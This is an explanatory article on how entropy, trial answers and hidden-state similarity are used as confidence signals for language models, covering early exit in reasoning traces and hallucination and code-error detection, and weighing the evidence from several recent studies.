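# Entropy, repetition and hidden-state similarity as signs of a language model's confidence, and when they mislead

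## What does it mean to say that a language model is confident?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes wrong answers as fluently as right ones. People who build on these models therefore want a number that helps them decide which answers to trust and which to check, and getting one from the model's own computation takes the least extra work. A confidence proxy is a number taken from that computation, or from the text the model produces, and used as a stand-in for how likely the answer is to be right. Common proxies are how concentrated the model's probabilities for the next word are, whether its answer or reasoning has started to repeat, and whether its internal states have stopped changing. Engineers use them to flag doubtful answers and to cut long reasoning short. But "confidence" can mean at least four things, and a proxy that tracks one of them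 may have little to do with the others.

### From a text to the next token

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through the phrase "So long and thanks for" with a vocabulary of only four tokens. Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". To produce text longer than one token, such as an answer, the program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation until the model produces a token that marks the end.

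Whoever runs the program chooses how it picks the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same text always leads to the same continuation. Sampling draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Temperature is a number that divides the logits before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.1, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.95, and at 100, each of the four tokens has a probability of about 0.25. Because temperature changes the probabilities without changing the order of the tokens or anything the model has learned, a reported probability is hard to interpret unless the temperature is also given.

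Shannon entropy condenses such a distribution into one number. Multiply each probability by its own base-2 logarithm, add up the results and flip the sign:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Token entropy is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, and it is low when one token takes nearly all the probability. Suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The likely token contributes 0.97 × 0.044, or 0.043, and each of the others contributes 0.01 × 6.64, or 0.066, for a total of about 0.24 bits. Four equal probabilities of 0.25 contribute 0.5 each, for a total of 2 bits, the maximum for four tokens. The "So long and thanks for" distribution has about 1.75 bits at the normal temperature of 1, and about 0.3 at a temperature of 0.1. *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) reports entropy in bits, while *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (Rakasi, Lalwani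 and colleagues, 2026) uses natural logarithms and reports it in nats (2 bits are 1.39 nats).

A language model passes the incoming tokens through a stack of layers to produce logits. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector of activations called the hidden state, which can contain thousands of numbers. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains that the last layer's hidden state at the last position encodes the whole context, and that a single linear map turns it into the logits. A researcher who works with hidden states is therefore examining the computation at least one step before it produces probabilities.

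The usual way to compare two hidden states is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It equals the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Only direction matters, so the similarity is exactly 1 for (3, 4) and (6, 8), although the second vector is twice as long. It is 0 for (3, 4) and (4, −3). In the vectors that models use for words, closeness roughly follows meaning. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, for example, "sweet" is near "honey" and further from "soup". But two nearly identical hidden states can both come from mistakes.

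### Interrupting a model that reasons

Reasoning models write a long text, called the reasoning trace, before their final answer. A chunk is a segment of the trace, usually a paragraph, after which one can take a measurement. Since the model continues whatever text it receives, an engineer can cut the trace at the end of a chunk, append something like "Final Answer:" and let the model complete the line with a trial answer. Trial-answer confidence is the average probability the model gives to the answer's tokens, usually the geometric mean, so two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.6. An answer persists when successive trial answers from one trace are the same.

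The main reason for doing this is early exit, which means ending the trace before the model does, to save computation. *Settle* (2026) found that 87.8% of 500 traces written by the model Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, reached a point after which every trial answer was correct. Among those traces, the median point came about a fifth of the way through. Stopping at those points would have cut the traces from 4,151 tokens to 1,704. But finding them requires the answer key and the rest of the trace. A stopping rule has neither, so it has to rely on a proxy.

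### Four things the word can refer to

Token entropy measures a model's uncertainty about the next token, which is partly uncertainty about wording. A model may split its probability between "The capital is Canberra" and "Canberra is the capital" even though every continuation gives Canberra as the answer. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) points out that this raises the average entropy exactly as uncertainty about the answer would.

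Certainty about the answer refers to how a model's probability is spread over whole answers, regardless of wording. Researchers estimate it by sampling several answers and checking whether they agree. Mudgal describes a small model that chose option D in a multiple-choice question with a token entropy of 0.000 bits, but answered D, A, B, D and C in five sampled runs. Taken literally, these results conflict, because a distribution with zero entropy yields the same token every time. The entropy must have been measured somewhere other than where the runs diverged, or under different settings. Either way, near-zero entropy on one run did not establish that the model would give the same answer again.

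We can also ask whether the model has finished the reasoning it needed to do, and whether its answer is correct. Correctness depends on the question and the world, so no quantity inside the model can establish it by itself.

All four can differ, as an invented example shows. A model is asked the price of twelve pens at a shop that sells them at three for $2 and takes 25% off orders of ten or more. In the first chunk of its trace, it calculates that four packs at $2 cost $8, and in the next two it repeats the multiplication. If we interrupt the trace after any of these three chunks, the trial answer is $8, with a probability of 0.98 on the "8". The next token is therefore almost certain, and the answer is stable. Yet when the model answers the same question ten times from scratch, eight of the runs end at $6, so over whole answers it does not favour $8. The reasoning is also unfinished, because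 the trace has not yet applied the discount, and $8 is wrong. In the next chunk the trace applies the discount and gets the correct answer, $6. If it had taken off 25 cents instead of 25%, it would have ended at $7.75, and the answer would have been wrong even though it was stable and the reasoning was finished.

*Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (Mo, Zhao and Geng, 2026) shows that this also happens in real traces. On one mathematics problem, a model gave the wrong answer, 37, in ten consecutive trial answers, then reached the correct answer, 46, when it was allowed to continue reasoning. A model asked for a trial answer gives one even if it has not yet worked out its answer.

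Researchers who define confidence mostly tie it to correctness. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) defines it as the model's degree of certainty that its generated answer is correct, and treats token probabilities as a separate kind of signal. But a model could strongly favour an answer for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, using simple visual tasks, such as judging which of two patches has the higher contrast, in which they controlled how strongly the picture favoured one option. They measured the gap between the logits of the two options. Among pictures of equal difficulty, a larger gap went with more correct choices. As the evidence grew stronger, the gap widened on correct trials and narrowed on mistakes, which makes sense if a mistake on an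 easy picture means that the internal evidence only narrowly favoured the wrong option. So in these tasks the gap behaves like a measure of the evidence. In complex visual reasoning, the gap still predicted correctness, but the full pattern disappeared.

Whether any of this amounts to confidence in the human sense is a separate question. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that scientists who attribute a degree of confidence to a model mean it literally. They think it is plausible that models have such states, though the evidence is inconclusive, and they doubt that current experimental techniques would track these states even if they exist. A proxy only has to predict which answers are right, whether or not the model has such states.

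### How to judge a proxy

One test of a confidence score is whether it ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with half credit for ties. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

The AUROC depends heavily on which answers are compared. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, construct an example with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the easy question are correct, and all ten have a score of 1. One answer to the hard question is correct, and all ten have a score of 0. The AUROC is 0.9 over all twenty answers but 0.5 within either question, because every answer to the same question has the same score. They also measured a smaller difference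 in five reasoning models, using the gap between the logits of the most probable and the twentieth most probable token as the score. The AUROC was 0.799 over all answers together, but a correct answer outranked an incorrect one to the same question only 58.3% of the time, so the score is less useful for choosing among answers to one question than the overall AUROC suggests.

Calibration is a separate measure of how well the probabilities match the observed share of correct answers. Of the answers with a confidence of 0.8, about 80% should be right. A score can rank answers well but be badly calibrated, or the reverse. Suppose a model gives 0.99 to every right answer and 0.98 to every wrong one, and half its answers are wrong. Its ranking is perfect, but its calibration is terrible. If it instead gives 0.7 to every answer and is right 70% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores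 are useless for finding the errors. Entropy is not a probability of being right, so its calibration can't be measured until someone fits a conversion from entropy to probability.

Models can also state their confidence in words or numbers, and studies disagree on whether stated confidence or token probability is the better guide. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that which is better can depend on the method of measurement, even when the answers are the same.

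A proxy that decides where to stop a trace should be judged by how much accuracy it loses for the tokens it saves. The net saving also has to account for the tokens used on trial answers. If a full trace has 10,000 tokens, and a rule stops it at 6,000 after using another 500 on trial answers, the gross saving is 40% and the net saving is 35%. Mo and colleagues tried 3,520 answer-agreement rules, and at a net saving of 28%, the best of them lost 6.0 percentage points of accuracy, while a rule based on trial-answer confidence lost 0.5. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition that after the stop, the model should give its answer rather than continue reasoning in the space meant for the answer.

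### Why anyone wants a cheap signal

Better evidence is available, but it takes more computation. One can draw ten more full answers and see how far they agree, or have a second model judge each answer. On short factual questions, however, Gabriel and Wang (2026) found in *The First Token Knows* that a single reading of entropy at the first meaningful token of the answer reached an average AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.793 for ten sampled answers grouped by meaning with a second model. Sampling required generating about eleven times as much text, not counting the second model's work. Mudgal drew five answers and passed doubtful questions to a larger model, which typically used around 640 tokens in total, compared with 30 to 120 for a plain answer.

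Sampling repeated completions to measure confidence is impractical for early exit, because it can use far more tokens than stopping early would save. A stopping rule needs a confidence estimate at many points in the trace. Suppose a 4,000-token trace is divided into twenty chunks, and the model finishes it ten times from the end of each chunk, using an average of 2,000 tokens per completion. That takes 400,000 tokens to try to save some of the original 4,000. Token probabilities and hidden states require no extra generation, because the model already computes them as it writes each chunk.

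How much less informative single-pass signals are than repeated sampling depends on the task. On short programming problems, Rakasi and colleagues found that single-pass signals took about a tenth of the compute but were only weakly related to whether the program worked. For a small Llama model, average token entropy had a correlation of −0.416 with passing the tests, compared with 0.842 for the share of sampled programs that passed. The comparison somewhat favors repeated sampling, since that method runs the tests themselves.

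## How is entropy turned into a confidence score, and how well does it work?

Token entropy is calculated for each step of generation, and an answer takes many steps. Turning these values into one confidence score requires choosing which steps to include and how to combine their entropies.

### Averaging over the whole answer

The simplest choice is to read every token and take the mean. If an answer has T tokens, and Hₜ is the entropy of the distribution from which the program picked token t, the mean token entropy is

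H̄ = (H₁ + H₂ + … + H_T) / T

A low mean counts as high confidence, and computing it takes no extra generation.

Averaging entropy over a whole answer can hide uncertainty about the fact the user asked for, because most of the tokens have little to do with that fact. Suppose 99 tokens of a 100-token answer are grammar or words from the question, with 0.01 bits each. The remaining token is the year the user asked about, and the model is split evenly between two years, which is 1 bit. The mean is (0.99 + 1)/100, or about 0.02 bits. An answer with 0.02 bits at every token has the same mean, although the model was nearly certain of every token. The mean also depends on the answer's length, so the same split between two years in a ten-token answer would give a mean of 0.109 bits.

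Wording distorts the score in the other direction, as in the Canberra example. An even split between two phrasings that open with different words gives 1 bit of entropy at the first token, the same as an even split between "Canberra" and "Sydney". *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts token entropy with semantic entropy, which measures uncertainty about meaning and always requires several sampled answers. With only one answer, one can't group alternatives by meaning, but one can measure token entropy at a point where the model has less freedom of wording.

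### Reading the token where the answer begins

Gabriel and Wang read the first token that carries content, skipping spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:". They take the K = 100 most probable tokens at that position, rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, and compute

φ = 1 − H / log K

Log K is the highest entropy that K tokens can have, so φ runs from 0, when the probability is spread evenly over all K tokens, to 1, when one token has all of it. An even split between two tokens gives 1 − 1/6.64, or 0.85.

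The test used 1,000 questions each from PopQA and TriviaQA, two sets of short factual questions, and three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The one-token score had an average AUROC of 0.820, with 0.875 on PopQA and 0.764 on TriviaQA. Agreement among ten sampled answers, grouped by meaning, reached 0.839 on PopQA and 0.748 on TriviaQA. Asking the models to state their confidence as a number did worse, at 0.700 overall. The one-token score's lead over sampled agreement was statistically significant in only three of the six pairings of model and dataset, so it is safer to conclude that the two methods did about equally well. Their scores also carry much of the same information. The average correlation between them was 0.67, and combining them raised the AUROC by only 0.021 on average.

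This method suits short factual answers because the first token often, but not always, settles which answer follows. If a model's two most likely answers are William Faulkner and William Golding, entropy can be low at the first token and high at the second.

### Making a reasoning model show its next answer token

*EAT* (Wang, McInerney and colleagues, 2025) measures entropy while a reasoning model is still writing its trace, before there are any answer tokens. Reasoning models produce a special marker when they stop reasoning and begin to answer. After each paragraph of the trace, EAT adds this marker to a copy of the text and measures the entropy of the next token. The model then continues the original trace. For some older models, the entropy is informative only if the words "The final answer:" follow the marker.

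A reading takes about as much compute as generating one extra token, because the model has already processed the rest of the trace. With 8,000 tokens of context, a reading took less than a tenth of a second.

The first token's entropy can be enough to judge confidence because the entropy of a whole answer is the entropy of its first token plus the expected entropy of each later token given the ones before it. None of these terms can be negative, so if nearly all the probability is on one answer in one wording, the first token's entropy must be near zero. But it can also be near zero when the probability is split between answers, for example when two possible answers both start with "William".

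The stopping rule tracks a running mean M and a running variance V:

M ← (1 − α)M + α × EAT

V ← (1 − α)V + α(EAT − M)²

With α at 0.2, which worked well in most of their tests, roughly the last five readings count. The program corrects V for having started at zero and ends the trace when the result falls below a chosen threshold. A single late jump in entropy can delay the exit. Suppose M is 0.5, V is almost zero and the next reading is 1.5. M moves to 0.7, and V jumps to 0.2 × 0.8², or 0.128. Even if every later reading equalled the running mean, V would shrink by only a fifth per paragraph and take 22 paragraphs to drop below 0.001. The rule also measures only change, so a trace whose entropy settles at a high value meets the condition just as well as one that settles near zero.

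On MATH-500 and the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, EAT used 12 to 22% fewer tokens than a fixed limit per question, without losing accuracy. Wang and colleagues simulated these exits by saving one long trace per question and working out afterwards where the rule would have cut it.

EAT did less well on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It saved tokens there only when the test excluded questions that the model could not reliably solve by the end of its trace, and it gave no gain on the full set. When the model could not solve a question, the entropy kept changing, so the rule let the model run to the token limit. On some other questions, accuracy fell as the reasoning went on, and EAT often missed the best place to stop. The result on the full set is the better guide to practice, because someone running a model on new questions cannot first remove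 the ones it can't solve.

Wang and colleagues also measured entropy after an ordinary paragraph break, without the marker. This takes the same amount of computation, but in their examples the readings were much noisier and had no clear relation to accuracy. They suspect the readings depend on whether the model is in the middle of a reasoning step or about to start a new one.

### Letting the model write a trial answer

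DEER, a method that Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, reads a whole trial answer instead of one token. Tan, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Zero-Step Thinking*, describe how it works. The program watches the trace for words such as "wait", which tend to mark a change of direction. At each one it prompts the model for a trial answer of *l* tokens and computes the trial-answer confidence

C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_l)^(1/l)

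where each p is the probability of the most probable token at that position. If C exceeds a threshold, the trace ends.

This score is still an average, so it can hide an uncertain token. If one token has a probability of 0.5 and nine formatting tokens are certain, the score is 0.93. DEER puts the formatting around the answer into the prompt, which helps the program find the answer and keeps those tokens out of the calculation.

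Tan and colleagues also give a variant, called Entropy, that averages −p log p over the tokens of the trial answer. Unlike true entropy, the formula as they write it leaves out every token that the model did not choose. A chosen token with a probability of 0.5 therefore contributes 0.5 bits, but one with a probability of 0.1 contributes only 0.33, so the less likely token looks more certain.

Using more than the one token EAT needs from a trial answer seems to add little. On MATH-500, with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Wang and colleagues computed DEER's confidence from five-token trial answers and found that it worked about as well as EAT for deciding when to stop, but took five times as much compute. They tracked both scores with moving averages, so the result compares the scores themselves and provides little evidence about DEER's own threshold or its use of words like "wait".

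Tan and colleagues tested DEER on the harder task of deciding in advance whether a model should reason at all. With a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, it skipped the reasoning for 8.4% of questions. The average length fell from 4,100 tokens to 3,912, and accuracy went from 93.0% to 93.2%. The saving was small, but DEER's purpose is to stop a trace that is already under way. In tests by Mo and colleagues, a rule based on trial-answer confidence did much better when used for that purpose.

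### How much a low average can save

Despite its faults, mean entropy has produced some of the largest reported reductions in computation. In *Think Just Enough*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) let a model work on each question for up to four rounds of 8,192 tokens. Their program stops after the first round if its mean entropy is below a threshold, which they set at the average for correct answers. Five to ten worked examples are enough to estimate the threshold, but each combination of model and benchmark needs its own. They tested Qwen3-30B and two sizes of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, on two years of AIME problems and on GPQA-Diamond. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen3's mean entropy averaged 0.244 bits for correct answers and 0.447 for incorrect ones. They report using 26.7 to 50.5% less computation than with all four rounds, with no loss of accuracy.

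The reported savings seem to count the questions stopped early, not the tokens saved. Each AIME set has 30 questions, and the reported AIME savings correspond exactly to 8, 11, 12 or 13 of them. A question that stops after the first of four equally long rounds has still used a quarter of its tokens, so stopping 40% of questions at that point would save only 30% of tokens.

The accuracy figures raise a similar doubt. Sharma and Chopra describe scoring the questions below the threshold by whether the full four-round run got them right. That would count a question as correct even if the model got it wrong in the first round and corrected it later. Elsewhere in the paper, the same method lowers GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME by two percentage points, and the saving for Qwen3 on that set is 24% instead of 43.3%. The study does support the claim that low entropy in the first round picked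 out questions the models could handle, since they eventually got 88 to 100% of them right.

Sharma and Chopra also claim that this signal comes from the advanced training, such as reinforcement learning, that reasoning models receive. Their evidence is that Llama 3.3 70B, which did not have that training, showed no significant difference in entropy between its correct answers (0.242 bits on average) and its incorrect ones (0.255) on GPQA-Diamond. But this is one model on one benchmark, and it differs from the others in more than its training. Gabriel and Wang found that entropy at the first token of a short answer was a strong signal in ordinary instruction-tuned models, including a smaller Llama. Llama 3.3's uncertainty may be visible at particular tokens and disappear in an average over a long worked solution, but the average alone can't show whether this is so.

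*Beyond the Context Window* (Olufadewa, Adesina and colleagues, 2026) reports a much stronger relation. Its system retrieves passages from a document collection, and a model answers from them. If the mean entropy of the first 30 tokens is above a threshold, the system discards the answer and gives the whole collection to a more expensive model. Over 2,000 answers, entropy and hallucination rate had a correlation of 0.85. When entropy was below 0.6, the passages supported 94% of the answers, and when it was above 1.8, 72% of the answers were hallucinations. On the benchmark LongBench v2, the system scored 56.9%, compared with 58.4% for sending everything to the expensive model. Across the evaluation, the average cost of a query fell from about 8.2 cents to 2.4 cents.

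The routing result is useful, but the correlation of 0.85 probably overstates how well entropy predicts the outcome for a single answer. If half the answers had been in the low range and half in the high range, the reported rates would give a correlation of only about 0.68 between the range and a yes-or-no label. The reported correlation may therefore describe rates averaged over groups of answers, which vary less than individual outcomes. Olufadewa and colleagues also gave the test questions misleading passages designed to trigger high entropy, so they partly built the relation into the test.

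### Does the shape of the curve matter more than its level?

Averaging entropy over an answer discards where in the answer it was high. Several researchers have tried to use that information, although they do not all define the "shape" of the entropy across an answer in the same way.

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *EDIS*, follow token entropy through an answer and count two kinds of event. A burst is a position from which entropy rises by more than a set amount over a fixed number of tokens. A rebound is a position where entropy exceeds its lowest earlier value by more than a set amount. If S is the average of the two counts, the score is

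EDIS = S × (1 + variance of the token entropies)

and a high value suggests an error. On 26,356 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, EDIS had an AUROC of 0.804, against 0.673 for mean entropy. Among the tenth of answers with the lowest EDIS, 91.1% were correct. Among the tenth with the lowest mean entropy, 61.0% were. They also used both scores to weight votes among 16 answers to each question. EDIS led by 60.6% to 50.9% over four benchmarks, but lost by 55.8% to 60.8% on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems.

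Shape may not have produced this advantage. Most answers soon contain a token with almost no entropy. From then on, a rebound is any token whose entropy exceeds the set amount, so reordering the tokens would hardly change the count. Length also matters, because the formula doesn't divide the counts by the number of tokens. If a tenth of the tokens are uncertain, an answer of 1,000 tokens has about 100 rebounds and one of 200 tokens has about 20, though their mean entropies can be identical. If wrong answers tend to be longer, that would also contribute to EDIS's advantage.

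Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, ignore order altogether. They collect the token entropies from answers that a judge model considers correct. For any value x, F(x) is the share of those entropies that are no higher than x. Their Calibrated Entropy Score for a new answer is

CES = √(F(mean entropy) × F(maximum entropy))

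The maximum reveals high entropy at a single token, which the mean can hide. If half of the reference entropies are at most 0.02 bits and 95% are at most 1 bit, the 100-token answer with the undecided year scores √(0.5 × 0.95), or 0.69. An answer with 0.02 bits at every token scores 0.5.

Villani and colleagues tried ten models on eight question-answering datasets. In all 80 combinations, the entropies from correct and hallucinated answers had significantly different distributions even after they removed the difference in means. But they pooled the tokens from hundreds of answers, and with so many data points even a slight difference is statistically significant. CES detected hallucinations only slightly better than mean entropy did. In the detailed results for Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini, it had the higher AUROC in 10 of 16 model-dataset pairs, and the average gain was about 0.005. Llama's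 AUROC rose from 0.606 to 0.627 on DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset, but fell from 0.727 to 0.719 on TriviaQA. The researchers built the reference from the same answers they used to test the score, so even these gains may be overestimates. The score is also less able to detect errors in answers shorter than ten tokens, and it cannot flag an error whose entropies look like those of a correct answer.

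Zhao (2026) makes the boldest claim about shape, in *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, but uses a different entropy. After each step of a worked solution, Zhao has the model complete the solution five times and calculates the entropy of the five final answers. The entropy is zero if all five agree, 0.72 bits if they split four to one, and 0.97 bits if they split three to two. Zhao calls a solution monotone if this entropy never rises by more than a tiny tolerance from one step to the next. A solution whose answers split four to one, then three to two, and then all agree is not monotone, even though it ends in agreement.

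Qwen2.5-7B was tested on 300 problems from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. It got 68.8% of its monotone solutions right, meaning those in which entropy fell at every step, compared with 46.8% of the others. The total fall in entropy from the first step to the last had almost no correlation with correctness. Zhao concluded that it matters whether entropy falls at every step, not how far it falls overall. On the full GSM8K dataset, 93.2% of monotone solutions were correct, compared with 81.7% of the others. On the full MATH-500 dataset, the figures were 63.7% and 30.4%.

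Cochran (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, repeated the study with four models, using a preregistered analysis plan. Zhao's finding that monotone solutions are more accurate held up. With the same Qwen model, they were more accurate by 9.6 percentage points on GSM8K and 27.5 on MATH-500, and for every model and dataset, more rises in entropy went with lower accuracy. Zhao's finding that the total fall in entropy is uninformative held only in some settings. For Qwen, the total fall was again uninformative on GSM8K, but on MATH-500, where Zhao had not measured it, its correlation with correctness was 0.41.

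Cochran then tried a simpler score, the entropy at the last step, in a comparison that was not part of the registered plan. For Qwen on MATH-500, the last-step entropy had an AUROC of 0.771, compared with 0.690 for the number of rises and 0.569 for Zhao's yes-or-no test. Across the eight pairings of model and dataset, it did better than the yes-or-no test every time and better than the number of rises seven times. The number of rises is the fairer comparison, because the yes-or-no test has only two values and can't rank solutions within either group. The last-step result also explains why the total fall in entropy sometimes works. The total fall is the first step's entropy minus the last step's, so it does well wherever the last-step entropy does.

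Part of last-step entropy's advantage over the number of rises comes from how Cochran scored the solutions. A solution counted as correct if the majority of the last five answers was correct, and the same five answers determine the last-step entropy. When Cochran rescored 100 MATH-500 problems using the answer in the original solution, the AUROC of last-step entropy dropped from 0.772 to 0.698, while that of the number of rises stayed at 0.660. The lead therefore shrank from 0.112 to 0.038.

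Zhao's yes-or-no test also works poorly on long traces, because entropy has more chances to rise at least once. For a model that DeepSeek trained to imitate its reasoning model R1, only 17 of 1,319 GSM8K solutions and 3 of 500 MATH-500 solutions were monotone. Last-step entropy still had AUROCs of 0.812 and 0.786 on the two datasets. But Cochran's 600-token limit cut off many of this model's solutions, so the score may have partly detected unfinished reasoning.

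For early exit, the first few steps matter most. Zhao found that the first two changes in entropy accounted for 76% of the accuracy gap between monotone and non-monotone solutions. For the same Qwen model, Cochran got 50% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH-500.

These studies all find that averaging entropy over the whole answer loses useful information. The evidence that the shape of the entropy's path matters more than its level is much weaker. Reordering the tokens would not change CES and would often barely change EDIS. When Cochran compared the entropy's path directly with its final value, the final value was usually the better guide. That fits the results for EAT and first-token confidence, which also measure entropy at a single point close to the answer.

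### What each score needs

Some scores require more access to the model's computation than others, which often determines whether people can use them with a commercial model.

| Score | Access to the model | Extra generation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy, as in Sharma and Chopra | 20 most probable tokens at each position | None |
| First-token confidence, Gabriel and Wang | 100 most probable tokens at one position | None |
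| EAT, Wang and colleagues | All next-token probabilities, or the text of the trace and a second model | About one token per reading |
| DEER, as in Tan and colleagues | Probability of each token in the trial answer | One short trial answer per reading |
| EDIS, Zhu and colleagues | All next-token probabilities at each position | None |
| CES, Villani and colleagues | All or the most probable tokens at each position, plus a set of reference answers | None for a new answer |
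| Entropy of sampled answers, Zhao | Text only, but the user must be able to continue a partial solution | About 1,500 tokens per question in total |

Calculating entropy from only the most probable tokens changes its value more than how well it separates correct answers from incorrect ones. When Sharma and Chopra increased the number of these tokens from 5 to 20 for GPT-OSS 20B, the average entropy of correct answers rose from 0.685 to 0.884 bits, but the separation barely improved. An engineer who sets an entropy threshold using 20 tokens therefore can't keep it for a service that returns only five.

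If a provider shows the reasoning trace but hides the probabilities, a second model can read the trace and compute entropy from its own probabilities. Wang and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to decide when to stop a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They also used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to monitor Claude 3.7 Sonnet on eight AIME questions, and each entropy reading was ready before the next piece of Claude's text arrived. This entropy measures how predictable the answer has become to the second model, and the model that wrote the trace may be more or less certain.

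## Which wrong answers come with low entropy?

Under every entropy score, a concentrated distribution counts as a good sign, but entropy depends only on the sizes of the probabilities, not on which tokens have them. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.97 and "Sydney" and two other cities 0.01 each. The entropy is 0.24 bits. Swapping the probabilities of "Canberra" and "Sydney" leaves the entropy unchanged, but the model will then almost always name the wrong capital.

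Low entropy means that the model puts most of its probability on a few options. Such predictions are often right, because a fact that many texts repeat is easy to predict and usually true. But entropy may also be low on a wrong answer because the model has read the same mistake many times, because a stock phrase makes the next words predictable whatever the facts are, or because developers trained the model to give a fixed refusal. Sometimes the question itself assumes something false. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) gives the example of a user asking what a Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. If the model never read about such a study, it assigns the same probabilities to possible answers whether or not the study exists.

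### Code that fails its tests

A program is correct if it does the right thing when it runs, but a model assigns probabilities one token at a time. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, show two solutions to a task that required comparing every pair of elements in a list. One did so, and the other compared only neighbouring elements and failed. The two solutions' tokens had similar average probabilities, since a loop over neighbours is ordinary code.

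Rathnasuriya and Yang tested four open code models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of Python tasks. For each program, they averaged the probabilities of all its tokens, and then of only the least probable tenth. On the 164 tasks of HumanEval+, CodeLlama's passing programs averaged 0.962 and its failing ones 0.956. For the least probable tenth, the averages were 0.703 and 0.651. They describe failing programs as confident even at their least confident tokens, which is a little misleading, because those tokens averaged only 0.44 to 0.73 in failing code across all models and task sets. The averages for passing code were similar, however. Of 17 uncertainty scores they tried on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, a set of introductory problems, none reached an AUROC of 0.70, and mean entropy had AUROCs from 0.52 to 0.64.

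On BigCodeBench, whose 1,140 tasks make heavy use of software libraries, the relation reversed for two of the models. CodeLlama's failing programs had a higher average probability than its passing ones (0.956 against 0.943), and the gap was wider for the least probable tenth of tokens (0.730 against 0.602). QwenCoder showed the same pattern. None of the most certain tenth of each model's programs passed, whereas 114 programs picked at random would have included seven to ten that did. The failing programs also varied much more in their probabilities, so a group of unusually predictable failures may explain the reversal. These could be empty stubs or repeated boilerplate, but this is a guess.

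Where entropy is only weakly related to correctness, this is mostly because the score averages over many tokens that right and wrong programs share. Training also contributes. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, the mean entropy of OpenCoder's failing programs on MBPP+ fell from 0.475 to 0.240. The entropy of its passing programs fell by a similar amount, so entropy separated the two groups no better than before. The entropy of DeepSeek-Coder's failing programs also fell, but entropy became better at separating them from passing ones, with AUROC rising from 0.44 to 0.57.

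Recalibrating the scores does not solve the problem either. Rathnasuriya and Yang used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of passing and the outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure). For CodeLlama on MBPP+, recalibration improved it from 0.459 to 0.248. But 46% of these programs passed, and predicting 46% for every program gives 0.46 × 0.54, which is also 0.248. The recalibrated scores were therefore almost useless for finding the failures, even though they were no longer overconfident.

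Filtering by entropy still helped some models. On MBPP+, keeping only the most certain tenth of CodeLlama's programs raised the share that passed from 46.0% to 65.8%, and keeping the most certain quarter of QwenCoder's raised it from 65.9% to 80.0%. For OpenCoder, the same filter lowered it from 71.2% to 67.4%. Rathnasuriya and Yang therefore do not call these signals useless, but they advise developers to recheck any threshold for each model and type of task. They leave open whether larger models behave the same way.

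### Invented citations and honest refusals

Mason and Anand defend entropy in general but identify two cases where it misleads. They asked four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters 200 questions. Half had known answers, and the rest concerned invented people, papers, events and citations, or things nobody could know, such as future events. Entropy distinguished the answerable questions from the others with an AUROC of 0.757.

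Mason and Anand say that invented citations have lower entropy than real ones, the reverse of the expected pattern. Their explanation is that a model can fluently produce a made-up reference in the usual format of surname and year, while a real reference requires particular details that are harder to predict. This is plausible, and if it is right, the fault lies in both the training, which makes the format so predictable, and the score, which can't separate format from fact. But the evidence is thin. They report no separate figures for citations, and their set has 25 questions about invented references but no matching group about real ones. Two of their figure captions also disagree on whether fabrications in general have high or low entropy.

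Their remedy is to look up each citation in a database and use entropy for everything else. With enough budget to check 30% of the answers, this reached a final accuracy of 91.8%, compared with 90.2% for entropy alone. With a 10% budget, it did slightly worse than entropy alone, at 81.1% compared with 81.7%.

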